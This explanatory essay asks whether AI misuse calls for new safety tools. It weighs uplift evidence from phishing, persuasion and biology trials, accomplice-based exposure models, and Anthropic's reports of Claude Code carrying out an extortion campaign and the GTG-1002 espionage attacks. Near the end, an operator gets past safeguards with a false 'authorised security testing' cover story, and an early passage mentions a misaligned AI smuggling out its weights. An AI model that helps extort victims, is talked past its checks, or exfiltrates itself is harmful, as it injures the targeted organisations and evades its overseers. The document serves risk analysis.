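# Do people who misuse AI call for new safety tools, or can existing social controls cope?

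## What social control is, and the argument that AI weakens it

Social control is the sociologists' term for the ways a society keeps its members from doing harm. Albion Small and George Vincent introduced the term to sociology in 1894, but the idea is older. In the seventeenth century, Thomas Hobbes described how a state keeps order by civil and military power, and in the eighteenth, Cesare Beccaria argued that people avoid crime when punishment follows it. For example, few people want to poison a reservoir, fewer know how, and anyone with both the desire and the knowledge has good reason to expect arrest.

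Some AI researchers think AI weakens social control. An AI system can give would-be attackers skills and labour they would otherwise have to learn or hire, and it may help them hide. If these researchers are right, societies may need new safety tools, but if they are wrong, those tools could be costly and intrusive without protecting anyone.

### Six mechanisms

Upbringing controls people through norms they come to hold as their own. Children learn these norms from parents, teachers and friends, and as adults they refrain from cruelty without thinking about the police. The sociologist Edward Ross held that beliefs restrain people more than any government's laws do.

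Reputation discourages people from cheating or hurting others, because those who do risk shame and exclusion, and may lose friends, customers or a job. This only works if other people can find out who did it.

Markets restrain harm through price and refusal. A person who wants to buy a rare chemical or hire a skilled hacker has to pay, and either the seller or the bank that handles the payment may refuse.

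Police patrol, investigate and arrest. They sometimes stop an attack in progress, but more often they work out afterwards who was behind it. Legislators define offences, criminal courts impose penalties, and civil courts can order a wrongdoer to compensate the victim. Together, police and courts deter wrongdoing by making the expected punishment outweigh the expected gain. The expected punishment is roughly the chance of capture multiplied by the penalty, so anything that helps offenders hide weakens deterrence even if the law stays the same.

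Intelligence services look for people who are planning serious violence. They intercept messages, run informants and trade information with other states, and they try to act before an attack.

| Mechanism | Acts mainly on | Depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Upbringing | Willingness | Families, schools and friends who reach the person |
| Reputation | Willingness | Other people learning who did it |
| Markets | Ability | Harm requiring goods, skills or services that somebody must supply |
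| Policing | Detection | Offenders who leave traces, and few enough of them to pursue |
| Law | Willingness, and repair after harm | An offender who fears the penalty and whom a court can reach |
| Intelligence | Detection before the act | Plans that involve purchases, messages or recruits |

The security technologist Bruce Schneier made a similar list in his book *Liars and Outliers*. *Book Review* lists his four categories as moral pressure, reputational pressure, institutional pressure and security systems, which arose in roughly that order. *Review of Liars and Outliers* explains that morals and reputation were enough in small societies where everybody knew everybody. In larger societies, people could no longer learn reliably whom to trust, so they came to need institutions such as the police.

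Very little in the table keeps ordinary people from being *able* to do harm. In his 2013 essay *When Technology Overtakes Security*, Schneier observed that security mostly works "after the fact", in that states punish people who use objects to do harm but leave most of those objects on sale. A country can let people own baseball bats and arrest those who take them to a riot, as long as it can tolerate an occasional riot. When the possible harm is too great to tolerate, as with explosives or biological agents, governments restrict the objects or monitor people.

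Schneier feared that technology would keep adding to the list of things too dangerous for the after-the-fact approach. As it gets easier for one member of a group to destroy the whole, he wrote, and as the group grows, the odds that somebody will do it approach certainty. If each of $N$ capable people independently has a probability $p$ of carrying out such an attack in some period, the chance of at least one attack is $1-(1-p)^N$. With a million capable people and a one-in-a-million chance for each, the chance is about 63 per cent. These numbers are only an illustration, since nobody knows the real $p$. Upbringing, reputation and law lower $p$. For the worst weapons, societies have also relied on $N$ being tiny. A $p$ that is low enough for baseball bats may not be low enough for these weapons once $N$ is large.

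### Misuse, and AI that acts on its own

Misuse is a person's deliberate use of an AI system to cause harm, against the developer's intent. This definition closely follows the one in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind paper that sorts the dangers of AI by who, if anyone, means harm. The paper's other categories are misalignment, where the AI system knowingly causes harm that its developer did not intend; mistakes, where the system causes harm without knowing that it will; and structural risks, where harm results from interactions among many people and systems and no single one is at fault. The categories overlap. For example, a misaligned system might recruit a malicious person to help it smuggle out its own weights, the files that hold what a model has learned.

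An obedient AI system is therefore no protection against misuse, since the user supplies the harmful aim and the system may do exactly what he asked. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) expresses the user's new capability schematically:

$$C_{\text{user,eff}} = f_{\text{amp}}(C_{\text{user}}, C_{\text{AI}}, X)$$

Here $C_{\text{user}}$ is what the person can do unaided, $C_{\text{AI}}$ is what the system can do, and $X$ is whatever outside access the two have. The function has no measured values, and it allows for AI help that is useless or counterproductive. Its baseline is a person with no help at all, but a real wrongdoer without AI still has a search engine and perhaps some money. The fairer measure is therefore *uplift*, which is how much better the wrongdoer does with AI than with the best alternative, such as web search or hired help.

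Criminologists divide the subject a little differently. Campedelli (2025), in *A Criminology of Machines*, reports that Hayward and Maas distinguish crimes with AI, crimes against AI (such as corrupting a system's training data) and crimes by AI. Misuse falls mostly under crimes with AI. Campedelli thinks his field has focused on AI as a tool for too long and should turn to what autonomous AI agents do to and with one another. That is reasonable, but it is a different subject from misuse.

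The distinction matters for social control because misuse is something a person does. Many areas of law depend on intent and *mens rea*, the guilty mind, and *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) points out that such concepts do not apply straightforwardly to AI systems. They do apply to a man who asks a chatbot to help him defraud pensioners. He had an upbringing, he has a reputation to lose, and a judge can send him to prison, so it at least makes sense to ask whether the six mechanisms can still restrain him.

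The definition excludes a government that builds its own AI to repress its citizens, because that government is the developer and so is not acting against the developer's intent. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, discusses this danger under the separate heading of seizing power in his January 2026 essay, *The Adolescence of Technology*, and considers it probably the larger worry of the two.

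### Three meanings of "new tools"

People who agree about the danger can mean different things when they call for new tools. Some want *more* of the existing controls, such as bigger police budgets, more fraud investigators and more intelligence analysts. Others want *extensions* of those controls, such as a new criminal offence or a duty to report, which existing authorities would enforce in the usual way. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, which require developers of the most advanced AI models to disclose their safety practices, are extensions in this sense.

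*Tools of a new kind* are built into the AI service. A company can train its model to refuse requests for help with a weapon, or run a second program that detects and blocks dangerous answers. It can also use tiered access, which reserves a model's riskier abilities for users the company has checked. These tools all limit what people are able to do, at the moment of the request, before anyone has done harm. Pharmacists and gun dealers are partial precedents because they also turn customers away, but the products they sell can't assess what a customer intends to do with them, as an AI model can.

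Police use of AI does not fit neatly into any of this. *Superintelligence and Law* (2026) notes that authorities detect and punish only some violations because human time and attention are limited. AI agents working fast and at scale could for the first time bring "perfect enforcement", in which even the most minor infraction is detected and punished. On a budget this would look like more of the existing enforcement, but nobody has experienced living under it. *Superintelligence and Law* warns that it might leave no room for civil disobedience against unjust laws, obstruct legal reform, and give unprecedented power to whoever controls the agents. Schneier's book, according to *Book Review*, makes a related argument that society needs enough social pressure to prevent murder and theft, but not so much that it causes oppression or stagnation.

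So the claim that "existing controls suffice" is ambiguous. Someone who makes it may oppose any change, or may want twice as many detectives and a new fraud statute but doubt that making chatbots refuse questions will achieve much.

### Google DeepMind's account

The DeepMind paper makes the most compact case that AI weakens social control, in less than a page. Shah and colleagues write that social norms, domestic and international law, police, armed forces and intelligence services are "fairly effective" at preventing deliberate severe harm, although significant gaps remain. These institutions either make the harm impossible, as when police intercept an attack, or make it undesirable, as when the threat of prison deters most people. Highly capable AI could disrupt them in four ways.

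- AI could widen the circle of people able to do severe harm, by giving its users weapons expertise and the equivalent of a large workforce. Greater destructive power also makes an attack more attractive to those who want destruction. How much this matters depends on the offence–defence balance, that is, on whether the technology helps attackers more than it helps those who protect against them.
- AI could lower detectability by helping offenders evade surveillance. A smaller chance of capture means a weaker deterrent. But AI may equally help investigators see through the evasion, and Shah and colleagues call the balance here "somewhat unclear".
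- AI could outpace defences. Institutions adapt to new kinds of harm slowly, and norms, laws, monitoring and controls on the spread of dangerous technology all take time to build.
- AI could automate labour that an attacker would otherwise need from other people. He then depends less on helpers, and he can do more. One person today can use a car as a weapon; one person in future might use a fleet of them.

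The wider circle of people able to do harm and the automation of their labour both affect ability, which social control did little to limit even before AI. Lower detectability affects policing and intelligence directly and the law indirectly. Wrongdoers who need helpers run the risk that those people will refuse, leak or report them. This protection, which might be called an accomplice check, is lost when helpers are no longer needed.

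Each of these claims is about what could happen. The passage cites other literature and presents no measurements of its own. It concerns severe harm, which the paper defines as incidents consequential enough to significantly harm humanity. In April 2025, when the paper was published, most publicly known misuse was much less serious, such as political deepfakes and impersonation in scam calls. Shah and colleagues also wrote that early evidence suggested existing models did not meaningfully add to anyone's ability to cause severe harm. They use the argument to support a plan to block bad actors' access to dangerous capabilities before that changes.

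Much of this had appeared seven years earlier in *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2018), which predicted that AI would expand existing threats, introduce new ones and change the typical character of attacks unless adequate defences appeared. Its clearest example of expansion is spear phishing, a fraud in which an attacker studies a victim and writes a message that seems to come from a friend or colleague. Criminals used to have to choose between sending crude messages to millions and careful ones to a few, because careful messages took skilled labour. Automating the research and writing largely removes this trade-off, so more people can run the fraud, each of them can run it more often, and they can target people who previously weren't worth the effort.

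The 2018 report also argues, as the DeepMind passage does not, that AI might make people more willing to attack, because it increases anonymity and psychological distance. The evidence is suggestive at best. Military drone operators, who still have to watch their targets, frequently develop post-traumatic stress, so a technology that spared attackers the sight of their victims might remove an inhibition. If that is correct, even upbringing restrains people less than it did, since conscience would have to work on somebody who never sees the result. Brundage and colleagues also expected attacks to become harder to trace. In one of their invented scenarios, an assassin sends a bomb into a ministry inside a cleaning robot of the same brand the ministry uses, and investigators can trace the robot only to a shop where somebody paid cash.

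Allan Dafoe and Sebastian Farquhar co-wrote both the 2018 report and the DeepMind paper, and Amodei, who makes the case again in his 2026 essay, also co-wrote the 2018 report. Two of the three documents come from companies that sell AI models. These ties don't make the argument wrong, but the three documents should not count as independent confirmations of it.

### The argument in four premises

Put together, the case for new tools of the new kind needs four claims.

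1. AI raises what a few people can do.
2. Existing controls rest on conditions that AI removes.
3. Those controls will not adjust in time.
4. New tools would do better, at a bearable cost.

The conclusion needs all four, and opponents part company with it at different places.

Some people deny that AI increases what a few people can do, or at least that it does so by much. On biological weapons, Amodei reports that sceptics said in 2023 that everything a chatbot could provide was already on Google, and later that models offered theory but no practical help in obtaining a weapon. He repeats these objections in order to reject them, so a sceptic might have put them better. He replies that the sceptics underestimate how fast the technology improves, and cites Anthropic's own measurements from mid-2025, which suggested substantial uplift in several areas. Those measurements seem at odds with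 DeepMind's assessment from a few months earlier, though the two companies may have assessed different models or used different thresholds.

Others accept that AI gives people new abilities but deny that it removes the conditions on which existing controls rest. Amodei argues that it does, by breaking the link between motive and ability. Someone able to release a plague has probably spent years earning a doctorate, which takes discipline, and has a career to lose. Such people rarely want to kill strangers, and those who do want to usually lack the skill, which AI could give them. The objection he considers best is that they may still not do it. An epidemic might infect its author, it is hard to aim, it does not suit the military-style fantasies of many violent people, and it takes months of patient work, which most disturbed individuals could not manage even with constant help from AI. Amodei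 finds this "very flimsy protection" because motives change, organised terrorists are patient, and the wrong motive need only arise once. The philosopher Nick Bostrom has developed that last point into a general hypothesis about a "vulnerable world". The premise can also be challenged on detection. If AI helps the police more than it helps people hide from them, detection becomes more likely, and DeepMind's hedged claim allows for this.

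History offers evidence both for and against the claim about time. Schneier (2012), in *How Changing Technology Affects Security*, explained that defenders lag because a society has to adopt a new security technology as a group, which takes agreement, coordination and often a slow bureaucracy. Yet in his 2013 essay he conceded that "for the most part" society still wins. An opponent can use that concession to argue for relying on societal adaptation, which means reducing the harm done by an AI ability that has already spread, without restricting the ability itself. She could consistently accept the claim about time for biological threats and reject it for hacking. Amodei himself thinks defenders have some hope of keeping up with AI-led hacking if they invest properly, but much less hope against a pathogen, which spreads by itself while vaccines and treatment have to be organised across whole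 populations.

Finally, some people accept that AI misuse is dangerous but doubt that new safety tools are the right response. Some think the tools will not work, because anybody can download an open-weight model, an AI model whose files are public, and run it outside the developer's supervision. Some would rather put the effort into older chokepoints, for instance by requiring companies that make DNA to order to screen what customers ask for. Amodei supports such screening, but as a complement to AI safeguards, not a substitute. Others object to the tools' drawbacks. Shah and colleagues acknowledge that safeguards are often costly and can get in the way of beneficial uses, and civil libertarians will point out that a company that checks its users also learns a good deal about them.

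In 2013, Schneier accepted something close to the first three premises, for technology in general, but not the fourth. In his view, bans and surveillance keep dangerous technology from amateurs better than from professionals, erode liberty, and eventually fail to stop someone. He recommended resilience instead, building systems that can survive an attack, but admitted that it was hard to see how even this would do more than gain time.

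## How much AI adds to what a wrongdoer can already do

The case for new tools rests on the premise that AI increases what a few people can do. Testing that premise requires knowing what those people could do without AI. A chatbot that explains lock-picking adds little for a burglar who could have watched a video about it, and nothing for a locksmith.

### Uplift and the choice of comparison

For an attempt with a clear goal, uplift is a ratio of two chances:

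$$U = \frac{P(\text{success with AI})}{P(\text{success with the best alternative})}$$

If $U$ is 1, AI makes no difference to the wrongdoer's chance of success, and if it is below 1, the wrongdoer would have done better without AI. The size of the ratio doesn't show how much a gain matters. Doubling a one-in-a-million chance leaves it tiny, while going from 40 to 60 per cent is only a 1.5-fold gain but may matter far more. The ratio also leaves out savings. If AI leaves a fraudster's chance of success per attempt unchanged but cuts the price of each attempt to a hundredth, the uplift is 1, yet the fraudster can afford a hundred times as many attempts.

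The best alternative to AI differs from one wrongdoer to the next. For a novice without money, it is usually web search. A chatbot can still help him when the facts are already online. In Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?*, Jasper Götting of the non-profit SecureBio sees a stark difference between typing a question and getting everything put together, and having to hunt for the pieces and probably failing. Someone with money and contacts can hire an expert instead. An AI model that is only as good as the expert then helps only by lowering the price and the risk that the expert talks. For some crimes the alternative is older software, such as Photoshop, which people used to fake photographs long before image generators existed.

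Novices have the most room to improve, but they may not recognise a bad answer. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, suggests that people with basic university training in biology may gain more than novices, because they ask more precise questions and can judge the replies. A well-funded group, such as a state's hackers, already has experts and good tools, so AI mostly adds speed and scale unless the model is better than those experts.

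### Marginal risk

Uplift measures how much AI helps one wrongdoer. The increase in total risk to society also depends on how many people would try to cause harm and what stands in their way. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, call this increase the marginal risk and propose six steps for assessing it. They wrote the steps for open-weight models, but nothing in them is specific to such models.

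1. Name the threat: who would do what, by what means and with what resources.
2. Establish the existing risk, without the new models.
3. Describe the existing defences, both technical (spam filters) and legal (criminal statutes).
4. Look for evidence that the models add risk which those defences don't already handle. AI-generated images of child abuse, for example, may swamp the police who investigate such material.
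5. Ask how easily society could defend itself against the added risk, including with AI.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions.

Kapoor and colleagues checked seven earlier studies of misuse against this list and found six incomplete. They added that an incomplete analysis isn't necessarily wrong, but it is insufficient to show that open models have made society less safe.

They also assessed the marginal risk of open-weight models in two cases. They judged it low for finding security flaws, because attackers have used software to search for flaws for many years, defenders use the same software, and in early 2024 there was no evidence that anyone had successfully used open-weight models for this purpose. The marginal risk was considerable for fake sexual images of real people. Photoshop could already produce them, but open-weight image models let people without any skill make images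 of a specific person on a laptop or phone. There were already known victims, and the defences looked weak.

The low figure for software flaws depended on the paper's stated assumption that defenders would keep better access to the best tools and that improvements in models would not dramatically change the balance between offence and defence. Anyone who cites the figure now has to check that assumption again. The framework also cannot assess dangers that nobody has thought of, and it doesn't weigh risks against benefits. Some of its authors worked at Meta, which released the open-weight Llama models, and at Hugging Face, which hosts such models, so this side of the debate has commercial interests too.

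### Phishing

A phishing experiment illustrates why the comparison matters. In *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns*, Heiding, Lermen and colleagues (2024) recruited 101 people around universities, told them to expect targeted marketing, and randomly divided them into four groups to receive different deceptive emails. Of those sent an ordinary scam email, 12 per cent clicked on the link, compared with 54 per cent of those sent an email written by human experts. An AI tool that looked up each person on the web and wrote to them individually also got 54 per cent without human help, and 56 per cent when a person checked its work.

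The AI-written messages were clicked 4.5 times as often as ordinary scam messages and as often as messages written by experts. A criminal who already writes as well as an expert therefore gains no clicks from AI, but he saves time. The researchers needed about 34 minutes to study a target and write a message by hand, while the automated tool did both for about four cents. They estimated that AI could make phishing up to 50 times as profitable for large audiences. An earlier analysis, *Devising and Detecting Phishing* (2023), had put the cost for a criminal who uses AI at 25 cents for ordinary phishing and 34 cents for fully automated spear phishing, which left little reason to use the ordinary kind. Both results fit Brundage and colleagues' 2018 prediction that automation would remove the trade-off between sending careful messages and sending many.

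With about 25 people in each group, however, a single click changes the rate by four percentage points, so the experts could have been much better or worse than the AI tool. The experts also wrote one text for their whole group, whereas the tool wrote a different one for each person. The study measured clicks, which don't always lead to theft. On the other hand, only 60 of the 101 volunteers showed any sign of reading their email during the study, which suggests that the rates among actual readers were higher, and the models date from 2024, so newer ones may be more effective.

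The same experiment suggests that AI can also help defenders. When Heiding and colleagues asked the model Claude 3.5 Sonnet to look for suspicious emails, it caught 97 per cent of 363 phishing messages and raised no false alarm on 18 genuine ones. But 18 emails are too few to show that false alarms would be rare enough in practice. A filter that wrongly flagged one genuine email in twenty, which is too many for use at work, would still have about a 40 per cent chance of flagging none of the 18.

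### Persuasion

AI is now more persuasive than hired experts in text conversations. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, ran four experiments with 6,923 people and nearly 19,000 conversations. In the first three, people rated their agreement with a political position from 0 to 100 before and after chatting about it with either an AI model or a human persuader, without being told which. A control group chatted about something neutral.

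The AI models shifted opinions by 8.2 points more than ordinary members of the public did, 5.9 more than professional canvassers, 5.6 more than the best performers in a persuasion tournament, and 4.6 more than elite competitive debaters. The debaters had chosen the topics, had eight hours of paid preparation and were competing for prizes of up to £1,000. After eight hours of coaching, in which they could see what the AI would have said in their place, they still trailed by about 4 points.

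Coached debaters did match the AI once it had to write messages as short and as slow as theirs. Hackenburg and colleagues attribute the AI's advantage to volume, since the unrestricted models made about 37 checkable claims per conversation and the restricted ones about 12. The total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did, and people were largely unable to tell when a claim was false, so a swindler loses little persuasive power by lying.

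The fourth experiment used real money. People who had earned a £1 bonus could give any part of it to Save the Children after talking to an AI model or a professional canvasser. The canvassers' firm had raised funds for the charity for seven years. The AI model raised the average gift by 21.3 pence over the control group, and the canvassers raised it by 6.6 pence.

Most of these effects wore off. When the researchers contacted people again in September 2026, five to ten months after the political conversations, the effect of the AI models had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and that of the human persuaders from 7.3 to 0.4, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. The effect on donations had also disappeared. This should reassure people worried about propaganda more than people worried about fraud, because a fraudster needs to convince a victim only once.

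Still, these experiments differ greatly from a real crime. The participants had agreed to talk to a stranger and were paid for it, the sums were trivial, and the charity was genuine. A criminal has to get someone to keep replying for ten minutes and then get the money past a bank's checks.

### The biology trial

The gap between knowing what to do and being able to do it is wider for biological weapons, and there has been a proper trial in this area. By early 2025, according to METR (2026), an organisation that tests AI models, OpenAI's o3 did better than 94 per cent of expert virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialities. People wanted a trial because it was unclear whether a novice could turn such answers into laboratory work.

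*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 153 people with minimal laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, had eight weeks in a real laboratory in the summer of 2025. The researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the usual safety classifiers. The other 76 had the internet alone. Everyone worked without human guidance on five tasks, including growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus. Together the tasks imitate the procedure for making a virus from its genetic sequence. The staff who assessed the samples didn't know which group had produced them.

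The main measure was completion of the three central tasks. Four people with AI completed them (5.2 per cent), as did five without (6.6 per cent). That is an uplift ratio of about 0.8, but nine finishers are far too few to settle whether AI helped. The team had planned for success rates of about 19 and 40 per cent. At the rates observed, the trial had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds, so the lack of a significant difference is weak evidence that AI made no difference.

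The other results mildly favour AI. People with AI succeeded more often in four of the five tasks. The difference was clearest in cell culture, where 68.8 per cent of them succeeded, against 55.3 per cent of the internet group, and they did so about six days sooner. They were also further along at 21 of the 22 steps the team monitored. In a post hoc analysis, Hong and colleagues pooled all five tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI multiplied the chance of success in a typical task by about 1.4, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The best guess is therefore a modest benefit, though a slight hindrance is possible and a fivefold gain on a typical task is unlikely.

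Tacit knowledge, the kind that people pick up by watching and practising, may partly explain why models that beat virologists on tests helped novices so little. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model. Bad advice was another problem. Joe Torres, one of the trial's authors, says in the Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* that the models often quickly gave answers that looked plausible but were wrong. SecureBio and the think-tank RAND later reviewed the participants' transcripts and also found frequent incorrect advice, according to a summary in Homeland Security News Wire. Better chatbots will probably make fewer mistakes, but they won't give anybody manual skill. However, more than half of the novices without AI learned cell culture, a task that people had expected to be hard precisely because it depends on tacit knowledge.

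The trial was in some ways easier than a real plot, because the laboratory, equipment and materials were already there and nobody had to join the tasks into one project. But it may also understate what AI can do. The models are from mid-2025, the participants had four hours of training in using them, and 40 per cent of the AI group never uploaded an image to a model. Hong and colleagues warn against using their result as a worst-case estimate. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* cites a later analysis arguing that such trials understate the risk because the tacit-knowledge barrier is exaggerated.

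### Tests on paper, and tests without people

AI helps novices much more with biology done at a computer than with laboratory work. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), Zhang, Knight and colleagues gave 57 novices computer-based biology problems, with up to 13 hours for the hardest. Those with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95 per cent interval 2.63 to 6.87). Both this study and the laboratory trial used 2025 models, so the difference in results comes mainly from the kind of work. The novices with AI also beat experts on three of the four problem sets that had an expert score, but the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question.

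The models often did better alone than when novices used them. On SecureBio's test of virology troubleshooting, the Hindustan Times reports scores of 22 per cent for leading experts, 28 per cent for novices with AI, and 55 to 61 per cent for the latest models alone. The novices evidently failed to use much of the help available. They may learn to use more of it, or the models may come to require less input from them.

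Developers run their own trials before releasing a model. Zhang and colleagues note that Anthropic's tests of Claude 3.7 and Claude 4 showed notable uplift for novices planning how to acquire a biological weapon, and that this contributed to the company's decision to put Claude Opus 4 under stricter safeguards. They also criticize earlier trials for having as few as eight to ten participants. OpenAI and Google tightened their safeguards in 2025 too, and all three companies said they could no longer rule out that their models would help people with little scientific background develop biological weapons. Their inability to rule this out is a reason for caution, but it doesn't show how much uplift the models provide.

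A more recent trial, in the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) from the developer Reflection, shows how much the measured uplift depends on the baseline. Novices used either Beam or the existing model Kimi K3 to draw up a plan for reconstructing a virus, and did no laboratory work. The sample was small and one result was a large outlier, but Reflection concludes that neither model gives novices material uplift. Because the trial compared the two models only with each other, it can't show how much either adds to a search engine. And if each new model is compared only with the last one, ten releases in a row could each add a little and together add a great deal.

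Testing a model by itself, for example with exam questions, is much cheaper than running trials with people. *BioTIER* (2026), which introduces a test of whether models refuse dangerous biological questions, argues that trials with people are too expensive, slow and ethically constrained to replace model-only tests. That is true, and developers can hardly do without model-only tests when models change every few months. But these tests don't account for users who misunderstand a reply, lose heart or skip a step.

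Trials with people include users, but those users are not offenders. The participants in the biology trial received hourly pay and a bonus for finishing. They did not have to buy suspicious materials, hide their work from a flatmate or worry about the police, and they had no wish to hurt anyone. A real offender may be more determined than a paid undergraduate, or much less determined. These tests also can't measure how many people would try. If AI leads more people to attempt an attack, the number of attacks goes up even at an uplift of 1.

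### A plot of five steps

A small gain on each task can grow into a large one over a whole plot. Suppose a plot has five steps, each with a 30 per cent chance of success, and fails if any step fails. It succeeds with probability $0.3^5$, or about 0.24 per cent. If AI multiplies the chance at every step by 1.4, to 42 per cent, the probability rises to $0.42^5$, or about 1.3 per cent. The plot is still very likely to fail, but its chance of success is more than five times as high.

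The biology trial's interval gives very different answers at its two ends:

| Gain per step | Chance per step | Chance for the whole plot | Overall gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.74× | 22% | 0.05% | 0.22× |
| 1× (no AI) | 30% | 0.24% | 1× |
| 1.4× | 42% | 1.3% | 5.4× |
| 2.62× | 79% | 30% | 123× |

So the same data seem consistent both with AI causing the plot to fail and with AI giving the plotter nearly a one-in-three chance of success. Most of that range comes from the method, which relies on two doubtful assumptions.

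One assumption is that the steps are independent. In practice, success at one step tends to go with success at the others, because it depends on how patient, careful and capable the person is. In the extreme case, where anyone who manages one step manages all five, the plot succeeds 30 per cent of the time without AI and 42 per cent with it, an overall gain of just 1.4-fold. There is a hint of this in the trial. If gains of 1.42 (the unrounded estimate) compounded over its three central tasks, the chance of completing all three would rise 2.9-fold. The statistical model, which allows for differences in skill between participants, puts the gain for the three together at 1.32, with an interval from 0.69 to 2.35. The two estimates aren't perfectly comparable, because the 1.42 refers to a hypothetical further task, but they show no sign of compounding. Multiplying the plot's 0.24 per cent by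 1.32 once, instead of by 1.4 five times, gives 0.32 per cent.

The other doubtful assumption is that one pooled figure fits every step. AI seemed to help with growing cells, but for assembling DNA the group with AI had slightly fewer successes than the group without. The trial provides no evidence about obtaining materials or escaping notice, and if AI helps with only four of the five steps, the plot's chance of success is 0.9 per cent instead of 1.3. A step that already succeeds more than 38 per cent of the time cannot improve 2.62-fold. The interval is also for a single typical task, so five different tasks are unlikely to all fall at the top of it. The 123-fold figure is therefore the largest number this arithmetic produces, not a statistical upper limit.

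Forecasters don't seem to compound uplift across steps either. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, respondents were asked about a fivefold uplift in a repeat of the trial, and they associated it with a doubling of the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak. Compounded over five steps, a fivefold uplift would be a factor of 3,125.

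## Needing accomplices as a safeguard

The five-step plot was one person's work, but most large crimes have needed more people, such as specialists with the right knowledge, suppliers of materials and subordinates to do the labour. Any of them may refuse or give the plot away. The need for accomplices is an unplanned check that exists because large harms take a lot of work, so how far AI weakens it depends on how much of that work AI can do.

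### Aum Shinrikyo

The Japanese sect Aum Shinrikyo is the best-known private group to have tried to kill people on a very large scale. In the early 1990s it had thousands of followers, plenty of money and several trained scientists, and its leader, Shoko Asahara, wanted chemical and biological weapons. Members released the nerve agent sarin in the city of Matsumoto in June 1994, killing eight people, and on the Tokyo subway in March 1995, killing at least 13 and injuring thousands. The sect had meant to kill far more, but its attempts with anthrax and botulinum toxin killed nobody, and its plant for making sarin by the tonne never worked as planned.

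Secrecy made the staffing problem worse. Asahara gave the weapons work to a small circle he trusted, so a few young scientists took on jobs that a state would spread over many specialists. They could hardly ask outside experts what they were doing wrong. The work also left traces. Neighbours complained of fumes from the sect's compound, and police found chemical residue from sarin in the soil nearby. When a newspaper reported this in January 1995, the sect got rid of much of its stock. It then rushed to make the sarin for the subway attack because it expected a police raid, and the product was impure.

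Still, no insider prevented either attack. Followers were devoted to Asahara and had reason to be afraid, since members had already murdered a man who wanted to leave. Aum's need for staff did more to limit what it could make than to expose what it was doing. An AI model might have answered some of the scientists' questions when they had nobody to ask, but it could not have built the plant or hidden the fumes.

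### How exposure grows with numbers

Suppose $n$ people know of a plot, and each independently has a chance $q$ of exposing it before the attack. The chance that at least one of them does so is

$$P(\text{exposure}) = 1-(1-q)^n$$

If $q$ is 5 per cent, a group of ten has a 40 per cent chance of exposure, compared with 5 per cent for someone working alone, who can still give himself away by boasting or making an odd purchase.

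But a lone offender who uses a commercial AI service gives another party, the provider, a chance to expose him. If the provider spots misuse 30 per cent of the time, the chance that he makes no slip and the provider notices nothing is $0.95 \times 0.70$, or 66.5 per cent. His risk of exposure therefore rises from 5 per cent to about 34 per cent.

| People in the plot | Exposure without an AI provider | Exposure with a provider that spots 30% |
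|---|---|---|
| 10 | 40% | 58% |
| 3 | 14% | 40% |
| 1 | 5% | 34% |

On these figures, a gang that used AI to shrink from ten people to three would still run a 40 per cent risk, because the added risk from the provider would offset the loss of seven accomplices.

All of these inputs are assumptions, and $q$ in particular varies widely. A brother may never talk, while a stranger hired online might do so at once. One helper with a $q$ of 30 per cent adds as much risk as seven with a $q$ of 5 per cent, so a plotter gains most when AI replaces the person he trusts least. In a group like Aum, $q$ may be tiny. With thirty people in the know, a $q$ of 5 per cent would give a 79 per cent chance of exposure, yet Aum carried out two attacks nine months apart. Either it was lucky, or devotion and fear made its members much less likely to talk than that.

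Helpers can also expose only what they understand. The Soviet Union's Biopreparat programme employed thousands of researchers to develop biological weapons. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) recounts that most of them believed they were doing basic or defensive research. In the formula, $n$ is therefore the number of people who know enough to be alarmed, which can be much smaller than the number employed.

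The provider's 30 per cent is just as uncertain. It falls to zero if the offender runs an open-weight model on his own machines. Some offenders already avoid commercial services. Morris reports in *Chinese Hackers Are Running AI Inside Stolen Networks* that, according to Google, China-linked hackers have installed open models on cloud networks they had broken into. A provider may also notice too late, or know nothing about the offender except a false name. But a provider that does investigate may have a written record of much of what he did, which few human accomplices could supply.

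### The extortion campaign of 2025

Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (August 2025) describes a criminal who used the company's coding agent, Claude Code, to steal data and demand money for keeping it private. In about a month, this one operator targeted at least 17 organisations, including government bodies, healthcare providers and emergency services. Ransom demands ranged from $75,000 to $500,000 in Bitcoin.

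Claude searched for vulnerable networks, helped the operator break into them and sorted the stolen files. It studied the victims' finances to work out how much to demand, and wrote the ransom notes. In an ordinary gang, several people would share these jobs, and one of them might have balked at extorting an emergency service.

Anthropic gave no percentage for the AI's share of the work, and its descriptions of the human role are not quite consistent. Jacob Klein, the head of its threat intelligence team, told The Verge, as quoted by OODA Loop, that Claude was "executing the operation end-to-end". In November the company wrote that humans had remained "very much in the loop" in this case. At a minimum, the operator gave Claude standing instructions that included preferred methods and a cover story about authorised security testing.

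Anthropic did not explain how it discovered the campaign or whether anyone paid. It closed the accounts and passed technical details to partners, but by then the operator had already targeted the 17 organisations. This would hardly count as exposure in the formula, because even an accomplice who went to the police that late would not have protected the earlier victims.

### GTG-1002

Anthropic reported in *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) that a hacking group it calls GTG-1002 used Claude Code to attack about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and broke into a handful of them. The company believes the Chinese state sponsors the group.

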